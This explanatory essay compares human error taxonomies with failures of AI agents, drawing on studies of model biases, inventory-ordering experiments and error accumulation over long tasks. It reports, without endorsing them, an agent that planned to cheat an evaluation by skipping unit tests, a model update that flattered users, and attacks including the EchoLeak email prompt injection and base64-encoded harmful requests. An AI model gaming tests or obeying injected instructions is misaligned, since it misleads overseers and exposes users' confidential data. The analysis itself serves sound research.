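# Human Failure Modes in AI Agents: Which Are Inherited, Which Are Replaced and Which Are New

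## What counts as a human operator failure, and when does an AI agent share it?

Human operator failure is the part that people at the controls play in accidents, as when a pilot misreads an instrument, a nurse gives a dose late or a technician skips a test. According to Shappell and Wiegmann's *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000), 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents involve human error. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, estimates the figure for accidents in general at up to 80 percent. The field that studies these failures and what employers can do about them is called human factors.

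AI agents now do some of the same work. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. When an agent fails, people describe it as they would a colleague, saying that it forgot a step, panicked or cut a corner. The choice of word matters because each human failure has its own remedies, such as rest for tiredness or a second signature for haste, and these may do nothing for software that fails for another reason.

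### How an agent works

A language model is a program that continues text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers make one in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent using feedback, either ratings from people or automatic scores, such as whether a program passed its tests. The model can pick up human failings at both stages. The pretraining text contains many examples of people panicking, making excuses and following bad orders, and the people who give feedback have weaknesses of their own. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that users may reward answers that agree with them over correct ones.

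A model alone produces only text. The software around it, called the scaffold, passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. The tools might be a web browser, a coding environment or a bank account. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces most current agents to ReAct, a 2023 design in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and receives the result.

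An agent might be asked to find out why a shop's payment page has stopped working. The scaffold combines the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request and a list of available tools into one text and passes it to the model. The model writes a line or two of reasoning, then a request to open a log file. The scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the text. The model reads the whole text again and writes the next step. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the budget runs out.

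The context window is the text that the model can take into account at once: instructions, conversation, tool results and its own earlier output. An agent's only other record of its earlier work is any notes or files it can reopen with a tool. When a run outgrows the window, the scaffold has to drop or summarise some of the text.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of a software agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. A supervisor would call that an oversight in a junior engineer, but the comparison may not hold for the agent, because the scaffold may never have delivered the messages to the model. In that case, paying more attention would not have helped.

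### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

One of the most widely used classifications of human failure comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he sorts errors by what the person intended. When the plan is sound, a step carried out wrongly is a slip and a forgotten step is a lapse. When the person follows the plan but the plan is wrong, the error is a mistake. Violations are separate from errors because the person breaks a rule on purpose. The HSE guide gives a workplace example of each.

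- Slip: a chemist who was calculating ingredients for two reactions transposed the figures. One reaction ran with only 70 percent of the alkaline base it needed, and the explosion destroyed the plant.
- Lapse: a tanker driver had almost finished filling up with flammable liquid when a telephone rang nearby. The driver let it ring for five minutes, closed the valves, answered it, came back and drove off with the hose still attached. About a tonne of liquid escaped.
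- Mistake: an operator knew that a certain tank took about 30 minutes to fill. Someone had since widened the inlet pipe. The operator ignored the high-level alarms, on the reasoning that the tank could not be full so soon, and it overflowed.
- Violation: a steel erector fell 20 metres to his death while working without a fixed harness. The site had harnesses but nowhere to attach them.

The tank operator made a rule-based mistake by applying a familiar rule to a case it no longer fitted. People also make mistakes when they have no rule to apply, as in Reason's example of a junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for a different dose of an antibiotic. HSE calls the steel erector's violation situational, because the job itself made compliance very hard. Routine violations have become the normal way of working. In a study of Dutch railways that HSE cites, 95 percent of the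 workforce thought the work could not finish on time if everyone followed all the rules. Exceptional violations are rare and happen when something has already gone wrong, as at Chernobyl, where operators kept improvising to save a test they should have abandoned. Most violations of any sort come from people trying to get the job done, and very few are sabotage.

The division is useful because the remedies differ. According to HSE's online summary, training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which even experts commit, but better design of equipment and tasks can make them rarer. Training is the main remedy for mistakes. For violations, managers do better to drop impractical rules, explain the others and increase the chance of detecting violations. It is easy to pick the wrong remedy because, as HSE warns, people often take a mistake for a violation when the worker never learned the proper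 procedure.

Reason insists that errors are not random, because the same situations keep producing the same errors in different people. Certain conditions also make errors more likely, and engineers who estimate human reliability call these performance-shaping factors. Fatigue, stress and time pressure are the familiar ones, but noise, workload, distraction and poor instructions also count. Reason cautions that stressors such as fatigue and fear make an error more likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient for one. There is no agreed list of factors. Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, found that methods for estimating human reliability use anywhere from one factor to 50 or more.

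Several of these factors work through the body, which an agent doesn't have. Others can reach an agent only as text. A deadline, for example, may appear as a sentence in the prompt, and experiments are needed to find out whether that sentence affects a model the way a real deadline affects a person.

### The levels above the operator

Reason also argued that the operator's act is usually only the last in a series of failures. His "Swiss cheese" model represents the earlier failures as holes in successive slices, which can go unnoticed for a long time before they contribute to an accident. Shappell and Wiegmann admired the model but complained that it never specified what the holes were. To identify them, they studied more than 300 naval aviation accidents, later adding material from other military and civilian bodies. They developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)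 from this work, and it has four levels.

Unsafe acts are the crew's errors and violations. Preconditions for unsafe acts exist when the crew is tired, ill, overconfident, fixated on one task, badly prepared or poor at working together. Unsafe supervision occurs when supervisors give too little guidance, plan unsuitable operations, leave a known problem alone or break rules themselves. Organisational influences are the working climate, everyday processes such as schedules and incentives, and decisions about money, staff and equipment.

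Shappell and Wiegmann discuss an airliner that crashed into the Potomac River outside Washington in January 1982. The unsafe act was taking off in icing conditions with too little thrust. The captain repeatedly brushed aside the first officer's warning that the engine instruments did not look normal, and this failure to work as a crew was a precondition for the unsafe act. Shappell and Wiegmann also suspect a supervisory failure, because pairing a domineering captain with a weak junior co-pilot is a known hazard, though the accident report did not specifically address it. There were also problems with training and staffing.

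If an agent had been flying, only part of this scheme would need rewriting, because the supervisors and the organisation would still be people. The main problem would be the level of preconditions, since so much of it concerns sleep, illness and mood.

Eight kinds of human failure also turn up in descriptions of agents:

| Human failure | Usual trigger in people | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or biased judgement | Habit, distraction, a situation that looks familiar | A wrong action or answer that resembles a common right one |
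| Fatigue, including the vigilance decrement (worse detection of rare signals as a watch goes on) | Long hours, lost sleep, monotony | More errors, missed signals |
| Lapse or lost goal | Interruptions, waiting, many steps | A step left out or repeated, or work on the wrong thing |
| Panic | Sudden danger, too little time | Hasty action, narrow attention |
| Retaliation | Insult, threat, unfair treatment | Deliberate harm, or less effort |
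| Corner-cutting and rule-breaking | Time pressure, impractical rules, weak enforcement | Missing safeguards |
| Giving in to users, authorities or peers | A confident or senior person, a united group | Agreement with a wrong claim or order |
| Automation bias (too little checking of an automated aid) | An aid that is usually right, a heavy workload | Errors of the aid go through, as do problems it does not flag |

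### What researchers count as agent failures

Most researchers who classify agent failures have not started from this list. Ezell and colleagues come closest, since they borrow from human factors research the idea that an incident has a chain of causes, which they divide into three kinds.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffold. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that caused the model to flatter users. The company said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the flattery. Contextual factors are specific to a particular job, and include an unclear task, a faulty tool or false information. For example, a customer-support agent might give generic advice because a request limit blocks its access to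 the customer's order history.

Cognitive errors are the closest to the incident. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Their example is a coding agent that has to add payments through Stripe to a web application. The agent may overlook an existing route in the code and plan a duplicate (observation). It may miss that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly (understanding). It may write its own card details form when Stripe supplies a safer one (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution).

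The framework is harder to apply to real incidents because outsiders rarely have the records. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. This is a prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions placed in material it reads. Ezell and colleagues can say that the scaffold did not filter the email or stop the data from leaving, but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. In a person, the first would be a mistake and the second closer to giving in to pressure, and they would need very different remedies. Investigators would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning to determine which occurred.

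Albayaydh and colleagues worked from published tests instead. They collected 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 named benchmarks and evaluation frameworks, listed every error category in them (more than sixty), and merged overlapping ones until six clusters remained:

- errors in calling tools, such as invented function names and wrong argument values;
- planning failures, in which a plan meets each condition separately but not all of them together;
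- decline over long tasks, where agents lose the objective, reread files or repeat calls that have already failed;
- poor coordination between several agents;
- unsafe actions, after an ambiguous instruction or a prompt injection;
- tests that do not measure what they are supposed to measure.

Only five of the six clusters concern agents, because the one about tests describes a failing of the people who build benchmarks. Albayaydh and colleagues call their work a narrative synthesis, without the fixed protocol of a systematic review, and accept that another team might draw the boundaries between clusters differently. They see some support for their clusters because several of the papers arrived at similar categories independently.

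Their clusters remain a fair guide to where agents go wrong, but their numbers are now a poor guide to how often. In one of the planning results, GPT-4, a 2023 model, succeeded on 0.6 percent of multi-day travel plans; a later system with external checking programs reached about 65 percent. They also cite an early 2025 finding by the evaluator METR that models succeeded less than 10 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person more than about four hours. METR also found that the length of task that models complete half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and at that pace a figure from early 2025 soon goes out of date.

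Neither scheme has a category for deliberate rule-breaking, which is a whole branch of the human taxonomy and also occurs in agents. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests. Their framework would have to class this as a cognitive error, alongside honest misunderstandings. Fatigue, panic, retaliation and deference to authority have no category either. Most of the benchmarks test whether an agent can do a task, and few are designed to vary the pressure on it.

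### Four checks for a shared failure

To say that an agent shares a human failure is to make several claims at once. Four checks take them separately.

1. Is the trigger the same?
2. Is the behaviour the same?
3. Is the cause the same?
4. Does the same remedy work?

Behaviour and cause need separate checks even when only people are involved. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) contrasts two traditions in the study of error. Erik Hollnagel's records the phenotype of an error, which is its observable form, such as an omission, a repetition or an action too early. Reason's looks for the genotype, the cognitive cause. Phenotypes and genotypes do not match one to one. For example, Reason notes that an omission can arise at any of four stages: the person never planned the step, forgot the intention, left the step out during execution, or failed to notice the gap when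 checking. If an omission can have four origins in a person, then a missing step in an agent's log is very weak evidence of why the agent omitted it.

An agent's failure can't have literally the same cause as a person's, because a model has no adrenaline or sleep debt. The check on cause is therefore whether the failure comes from people, through the text the model learned from or the feedback that shaped it. A failure is inherited if it comes from people in this way and arises in the same situations as the human failure. A failure that resembles the human one but has a different cause is a look-alike.

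Suppose a clinic is moving 400 patient records to a new system. The written procedure is to copy each record and then compare its allergy entry with the original. Late in the afternoon, around record 300, a clerk begins to skip the comparison. An agent doing the same job also begins to skip it around record 300. A manager might say that both are tired.

The clinic can test whether the clerk and the agent skip comparisons for the same reason. The clerk sleeps and does the comparisons again in the morning. The agent also stops for twelve hours, but it resumes with the same text in its context window and keeps skipping them. When the clinic then restarts the agent at record 300 with only the procedure in its context window, the agent does the comparisons again. Its failure is a look-alike, because the build-up of text triggered it, whereas hours of work triggered the clerk's.

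In a variant of this case, the head physician sends a message at record 20 saying that the allergy entries are fine and the comparisons are a waste of time. The clerk and the agent both stop comparing, but both carry on when the same message comes from a temporary assistant. The trigger now matches as well as the behaviour. If the developer has another copy of the model, trained without human ratings, and that copy keeps comparing no matter who sends the message, this suggests that the failure came from the ratings, in which people rewarded compliance. If requiring two people to approve any change to the procedure also helps both the clerk and the agent, all four checks agree and the failure is inherited.

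The remedy check is weak evidence on its own. A checklist that requires a tick after every comparison might well have helped both the clerk and the agent in the first version of the story, even though their failures had different causes. A remedy is informative when it acts on only one suspected cause, as the night's rest did.

### The objection to human terms

Many people will think it is a mistake to use this vocabulary for software. "Tired" implies a body, "panicked" a feeling and "violated" an intention, and a reader who accepts the word tends to accept the explanation it implies. This causes practical harm. A manager who believes an agent is tired will schedule breaks, and one who believes it broke a rule wilfully may write a sterner prompt when the real fault is a scaffold that cut the rule from the context window. The same problem arises in human factors work on people. HSE discusses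 the belief that workers only need to take more care, and Reason calls it a bad mistake to treat errors in general as a moral issue.

A human term can still serve as a hypothesis. Ezell and colleagues state that they do not assume human-like cognition in agents. They define cognitive errors as observable flaws in output or behaviour, and use the categories to suggest what to look for. In one of their examples, some models that would normally refuse a harmful request comply when it is written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. If this is a failure of understanding, other changes of form that preserve the meaning should also cause failures, and models may indeed succeed at a task in English but fail at it in other languages. Panic can serve as a hypothesis too. Researchers can look inside a model for a functional emotion, an internal representation of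 an emotion concept that changes behaviour, without claiming that the model feels anything.

This seems right, but it only justifies terms that somebody goes on to test. An agent's own account of its reasons is poor evidence for such a test because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes down is not always the reasoning that produced its action. Experiments that change one condition at a time provide better evidence.

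In Reason's theory, nearly all human errors arise when the attention, memory or knowledge needed for the right action is missing, and the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The top deck struck a low railway bridge, and six people died. By the same theory, a program that has learned to predict likely text should fall back on the familiar in much the same way. Albayaydh and colleagues describe NoisyToolBench, a test of agents on incomplete requests, in which models tended to invent plausible details when they should have asked the user for the missing ones. The explanation they report is that the models are trained to predict the next token.

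## Why do agents make human-like slips and biased judgements?

Next-token prediction is only one explanation for a human-like error in a model. A model can acquire a human failure in at least four ways, each of which leads to different predictions.

- Imitation: the model reproduces people's errors from its pretraining text. Traces of the failure should then exist before post-training, and models that learned from different text should show it to different degrees.
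- Character: developers cannot specify what the assistant does in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. The failure should then change when the prompt changes who the assistant is or what kind of scene it is in.
- Ratings: when raters prefer a wrong answer, such as one that agrees with them (sycophancy), training makes such answers more common. The failure should then appear or grow after training on ratings.
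- Shared limits: anything that acts on partial information with limited computation needs shortcuts, and similar shortcuts fail in similar places. The failure should then shrink when the system gets the missing information or more time to compute, and a program that has never seen human text could show it too.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compared two open models before and after post-training. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score is an error in the human direction. On valid arguments, T5-11B's score rose from −0.03 before post-training to 0.50 after it, while OLMo-7B's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Post-training appears to have caused these shifts.

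A second experiment led Itzhak and colleagues to conclude instead that pretraining creates the biases and later training mostly brings them out. They trained each model on the other's instruction data (example requests with good answers) and scored every combination on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias profiles than models with the same instruction data. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping the profiles by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028.

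The difference is real, but a value of 0.104 indicates weak grouping. The two models differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so the result doesn't show whether the biases come from imitation or shared limits. The later training used example answers rather than ratings, so the experiment didn't test whether training on ratings contributes to the biases.

### Habit errors and likely words

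In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason attributes about 40 percent of absent-minded slips to strong habits. The person carries out a complete, orderly sequence of actions that belongs to another activity. *James Reason*, a British Academy memoir of the psychologist, mentions people who try their own key in a friend's door or spoon cat food into the teapot. Such slips are most likely when the task is routine, attention is elsewhere and something has changed. *Human Error* (2005), a web page that reproduces Reason's table of error types, calls them "strong-but-wrong", and the response is strong because it is usually right.

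Reason demonstrates the effect with a children's game. The first questions have the answers oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and the last is "What do you call the white of an egg?" Most people say "yolk" because the rhymes have primed the sound, the word is associated with eggs, and the correct answer, albumen, is a rare word.

A habit slip and a wrong prediction can be compared step by step:

1. The person takes in the situation. The model processes the text in its context window.
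2. In the person, the situation brings up actions that have suited similar situations. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, using patterns from its training.
3. The person may check the habitual action against the intention, and if attention is elsewhere, the habit wins. In the model, the detail that makes this case an exception has to outweigh the common pattern.
4. The person carries on with the habitual sequence. The model adds the chosen token to the text and predicts the next one from a text that now contains the error.

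The comparison fails in two ways. A person's habits come from practice, whereas a model's come largely from what other people wrote. People also slip mainly when they are distracted, but a model can slip without distraction. If the analogy otherwise holds, common answers should always have an advantage in models, even in mechanical tasks with a single right answer.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) made this prediction, and added that the probability of the question should matter less than that of the answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested it on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but o1 decoded 92 percent of messages correctly when the answer was highly probable text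 and 47 percent when it was highly improbable. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones. These percentages are two years old and are weak evidence about current models, but they show that training o1 for reasoning had not removed the effect.

### The newsvendor's order

Judgement is harder to score than a cipher because there is often no agreed right answer. An exception is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand, unsold units are worthless, and every unit short is a lost sale.

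Suppose a unit sells for 12 francs and costs 9, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. One more unit is worth ordering as long as 12 francs times the chance of selling it is at least 9 francs, so the chance must be at least 75 percent. Demand reaches 75 units about 75 percent of the time, which makes 75 the best order. If a unit costs only 3 francs, a 25 percent chance is enough and the best order rises to 225. In general, the best order q* satisfies:

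P(demand ≤ q*) = (price − cost) / price

People order too close to the average demand of about 150. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested three models on the problem without giving them the formula. Each model played 15 rounds on each of ten demand sequences, and was told the actual demand and its profit after every round. The table compares the models' average orders with those of people in an experiment from 2000. It also shows the average profit a seller would earn by placing each order every time.

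| Who orders | Order at cost 9 | Expected profit | Order at cost 3 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 75 | 114 | 225 | 1,017 |
| People | 134 | 46 | 177 | 970 |
| GPT-4 | 175 | −84 | 182 | 979 |
| GPT-4o | 169 | −61 | 176 | 968 |
| LLaMA-8B | 158 | −22 | 148 | 897 |

At a cost of 9 francs, any order above 151 loses money on average. People ordered fewer than that, and all three models ordered more.

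Liu and colleagues' description of this as a stronger form of the human bias is only partly right. A pull towards the average would leave the low-margin orders between 75 and 150, but the models ordered more than the average. When the cost tripled, GPT-4 also cut its order by only 7 units, while people cut theirs by 43. This looks more like ignoring the cost than anchoring on average demand.

The models' written explanations repeatedly mentioned "balance". They emphasized the risk of unsold stock when the margin was high and of lost sales when it was low, which is backwards. In one low-margin round, after high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units.

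In another experiment, Liu and colleagues supplied the formula and moved demand to between 901 and 1,200. No sensible order could then lose money, so fear of loss cannot explain the errors that remained. GPT-4 came within about 1.3 percent of the best order and GPT-4o within about 0.1 percent. LLaMA-8B was still 11 percent short in one condition, partly because it put the wrong ratio into the formula.

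Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, ran a similar test on five models and measured the pull towards average demand μ with an anchor factor α:

order = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ)

An α of 0 means the order is the best one, 1 means it equals average demand, and anything above 1 means it falls on the opposite side of the average from the best order. With a high margin, GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task, GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. GPT-4's order of 175 units in the low-margin case corresponds to an α of about 1.3.

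The two studies reached opposite results on demand-chasing, which means moving the next order towards the last demand figure. Liu and colleagues found far more of it in models than in people, while Zhao and colleagues found less. Liu and colleagues counted the direction of each change. People left 59 to 72 percent of their orders unchanged, so any model that adjusts every round will look extreme by comparison. Zhao and colleagues used the correlation between each order and the previous demand. Until someone applies both measures to the same models, it will remain unclear whether models chase demand more than people do.

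Zhao and colleagues also ran the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next in line. Among both people and models, small changes in customer demand tend to grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest swings, although it did very well on the newsvendor problem. When the agents could see information about their partners, one measure of the swings fell from 13.78 to 4.45 for Qwen-2.5. Sharing information is also a standard remedy in human supply chains, so its success here fits the shared-limits route.

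Missing information explains only some of these errors. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that agents, like people, give too little weight to goods they have ordered but not yet received.

### Anchoring, framing and sunk cost

Psychologists have simpler tests for single biases. Anchoring shifts people's estimates toward a number that happens to be mentioned. Framing changes people's choices by describing the same options as gains or losses. The sunk cost effect, also called escalation of commitment, keeps people in a failing project because of what they have already spent on it.

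The training text includes famous experiments on these biases and their results, so a model might simply reproduce the published findings. To account for this, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, both textbook versions of the experiments and altered versions with invented content. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions, each with and without an irrelevant addition such as a suggested number.

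| Bias | People | gpt-oss-120B, experiment not named (Bose) | Average of seven models (Kraishan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 on known facts, 0.95 on invented quantities | +0.16 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.34 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | −0.07 |

For each bias, the first two columns of figures use the same scale. Kraishan's scores run from −1 to 1, and a minus sign means the models moved in the opposite direction to people.

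Anchoring is the only one of the three that appears in the human direction without prompting. The anchor had no effect when gpt-oss-120B had learned the answer, but when no answer existed, the model more or less gave the anchor as its answer. Bose points out that the second result may not be a bias, since the anchor was the only information available. People, by contrast, are partly swayed by an anchor even when they know something about the subject.

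The framing effect, by contrast, was absent until the prompt named the experiment, and then it rose to 0.62 in the textbook version and 0.79 in the altered one. A model that was only recalling the published figures should have shown a weaker effect on new content. The model may instead have learned how participants in a framing experiment are supposed to behave. Adding one sentence that described the agent as sceptical and independent-minded reversed the textbook effect to −0.32. Both results fit the character route, though Bose used only one scenario for each version.

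In Kraishan's tests, framing moved models in the opposite direction from people, and Zhao and colleagues found no human-like framing effect in newsvendor orders either. An auditor who tests only for the human-like effect may therefore miss a shift of similar size the other way. Kraishan found an even larger reversal for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, but the average of −0.59 is unreliable because results varied so widely across the five test items. Kraishan suggests that training on human preference ratings may have pushed models past neutrality, towards answers that sound rational, and so produced the opposite of a human bias. This explanation remains a guess.

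*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated a classic sunk-cost experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played an executive at a company with two divisions, one of which had received $10 million, chosen either by the model or by a predecessor. After learning how that division had done, the model divided another $20 million between the two. People put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model instead gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen ($4.65 million) than to one a predecessor had chosen ($5.18 million).

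The result was very different in other settings. When two agents discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2 percent of runs. In another version, the prompt described an executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce, and had a child's tuition to pay. The model gave that division 69 percent of a $50 million budget on average. It seems to have filled in the character from its knowledge of people, but this is poor evidence of a sunk cost effect because the stock options gave the executive a selfish reason to keep the division alive.

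### Stronger models and longer reasoning

GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right order and then adjusted away from it, which Liu and colleagues call a "paradox of intelligence". The newsvendor results do not support the broader claim in CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* that smarter models are more likely to act irrationally. Without the formula, GPT-4 did better than people and both other models when the margin was high. With the formula and no risk of loss, the weakest model made by far the largest errors. An earlier study that Liu and colleagues cite supports the claim better. It found that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with objective answers but showed stronger human-like biases on questions of preference. Chen, one of the three newsvendor researchers, told CUHK Business School that biases persist in newer models for partly different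 reasons, but the article gives no figures.

The opposite claim is that reasoning removes bias, based on the theory that people's biases arise in quick, intuitive thinking and that slow deliberation can correct them. Kraishan compared reasoning models with versions that answer directly and found the reasoning models no less biased. Their bias scores were 0.03 higher on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Bias also did not reliably shrink as a model wrote more reasoning. However, the range of reasoning lengths was limited. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 tokens of reasoning, and GPT-5.1 fewer than 120.

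*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that requiring models to explain themselves before choosing can worsen position bias, the tendency to prefer an option because of its place in a list. Among four small open models, the estimated bias rose sharply in three, including from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and changed direction in the fourth.

Yet deliberation did help in the newsvendor problem. A prompt that Zhao and colleagues wrote to encourage slow, reflective thinking cut Qwen-2.5's anchor factor from 0.7 to 0.255. This is probably because a newsvendor order can be calculated, so extra reasoning steps can help the model work it out. The management decisions in Kraishan's study can't be calculated this way, and longer reasoning may lead to the same answer.

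For stock orders, then, giving the agent the formula is a better remedy than asking it to think more. But two cases from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) suggest that the formula should not be binding. In one, demand rose from about 100 to 122, 121 and then 145, and a Gemini model treated the rise as lasting and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. In the other, a formula recommended ordering nothing because 936 units were supposedly on their way. The Gemini model inferred that some of those orders had been lost, estimated the real stock at 390, and ordered 210 more. It could not have made that correction if it had been required to follow the formula.

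## Do agents get tired?

People who watch for rare events miss more of them as the watch goes on. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a clock test to find out why radar operators overlooked signals. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step, which the observer had to report. After about half an hour, observers began to miss more of the double steps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It gets worse with sleep loss and is reversed by rest.

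Resource theory is the leading explanation for cognitive fatigue, according to *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (Hod, 2026). The theory is that sustained attention gradually uses up a limited mental resource, even when the task is easy.

Hod also calculated how a rising error rate affects someone who must start again after every mistake, such as a person building a house of cards. If the chance of placing each card stays constant, everyone eventually finishes, but a worker who tires may not. If the house needs N cards and s(t) is the chance of placing a card at attempt t, the chance of completing the house around attempt t is roughly s(t)^N. When s(t) falls in proportion to t^(−1/N), the chance of completing the house falls in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all attempts is infinite, so everyone still finishes. If s(t) falls as a steeper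 power of t, the sum is finite and some workers never finish. For a five-card house, the dividing line is a success rate that halves each time the number of attempts grows 32-fold. These results are mathematical, and Hod did not test them on real workers.

A language model has no such resource to use up. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during a run. If later steps are no harder than earlier ones and the tools keep working, any decline in performance must come from the text in the context window.

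### Small errors over many steps

An agent can fail at long tasks without getting any worse as it works. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent cannot repair an error, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the task length H that a model completes with probability s:

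H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent gives it the same chance on a 693-step task, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step makes the feasible task ten times longer.

Now suppose accuracy falls evenly from 99 percent at the first step to 95 percent at the hundredth. The chance of finishing drops to about 5 percent. But an agent with a steady accuracy of 97 percent also finishes about 5 percent of the time, so researchers can't tell from the success rate on whole tasks whether an agent's accuracy declines. They have to score the individual steps without counting one early mistake again at every later step.

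### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues did this with a simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. The model only had to carry out the steps, because it was given the plan in the words and the knowledge in the dictionary. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

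All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

Either the length of the context or the errors in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, while smaller ones still lost some accuracy as the context grew. Raising the share of errors lowered accuracy further, even for the largest models.

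Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and trace it to how models learn. A model trained to continue text will tend to continue a page of wrong sums with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains good examples.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The test software also deleted their earlier reasoning from the context, which may have led them to work out each turn afresh. Their written reasoning fits the second explanation, because it didn't refer to earlier answers.

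Reasoning also helped when models had to add up many words in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with at least 80 percent success, which by the formula means about one error in 10,000 additions. The next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432.

Telling the model to check its earlier total before continuing helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the checks filled their context window sooner, and their performance then collapsed faster. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could see fewer turns.

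How often self-conditioning spoils real work is less certain. Sinha and colleagues searched failed runs that other researchers had annotated for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). These are rough upper estimates, because an agent that never understood the task will also repeat its mistakes.

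### Longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, sorted by how long each would take a person. Average success fell from 76.3 percent on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1 percent on tasks of two hours or more.

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44, but document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. This is likely because a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25.

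Results from ten models are poor evidence that agents decline during a run. Khanal and colleagues argue from these results that success falls faster as tasks get longer than a constant error rate would predict, which would suggest that errors lead to more errors. Their prediction treats a long task as four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks, so it should have succeeded on 0.758⁴, or 33 percent, of long ones, but it managed 22.2 percent. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. Mistral 24B, for example, succeeded on 62.6 percent of long tasks, against a prediction of 29.5 percent.

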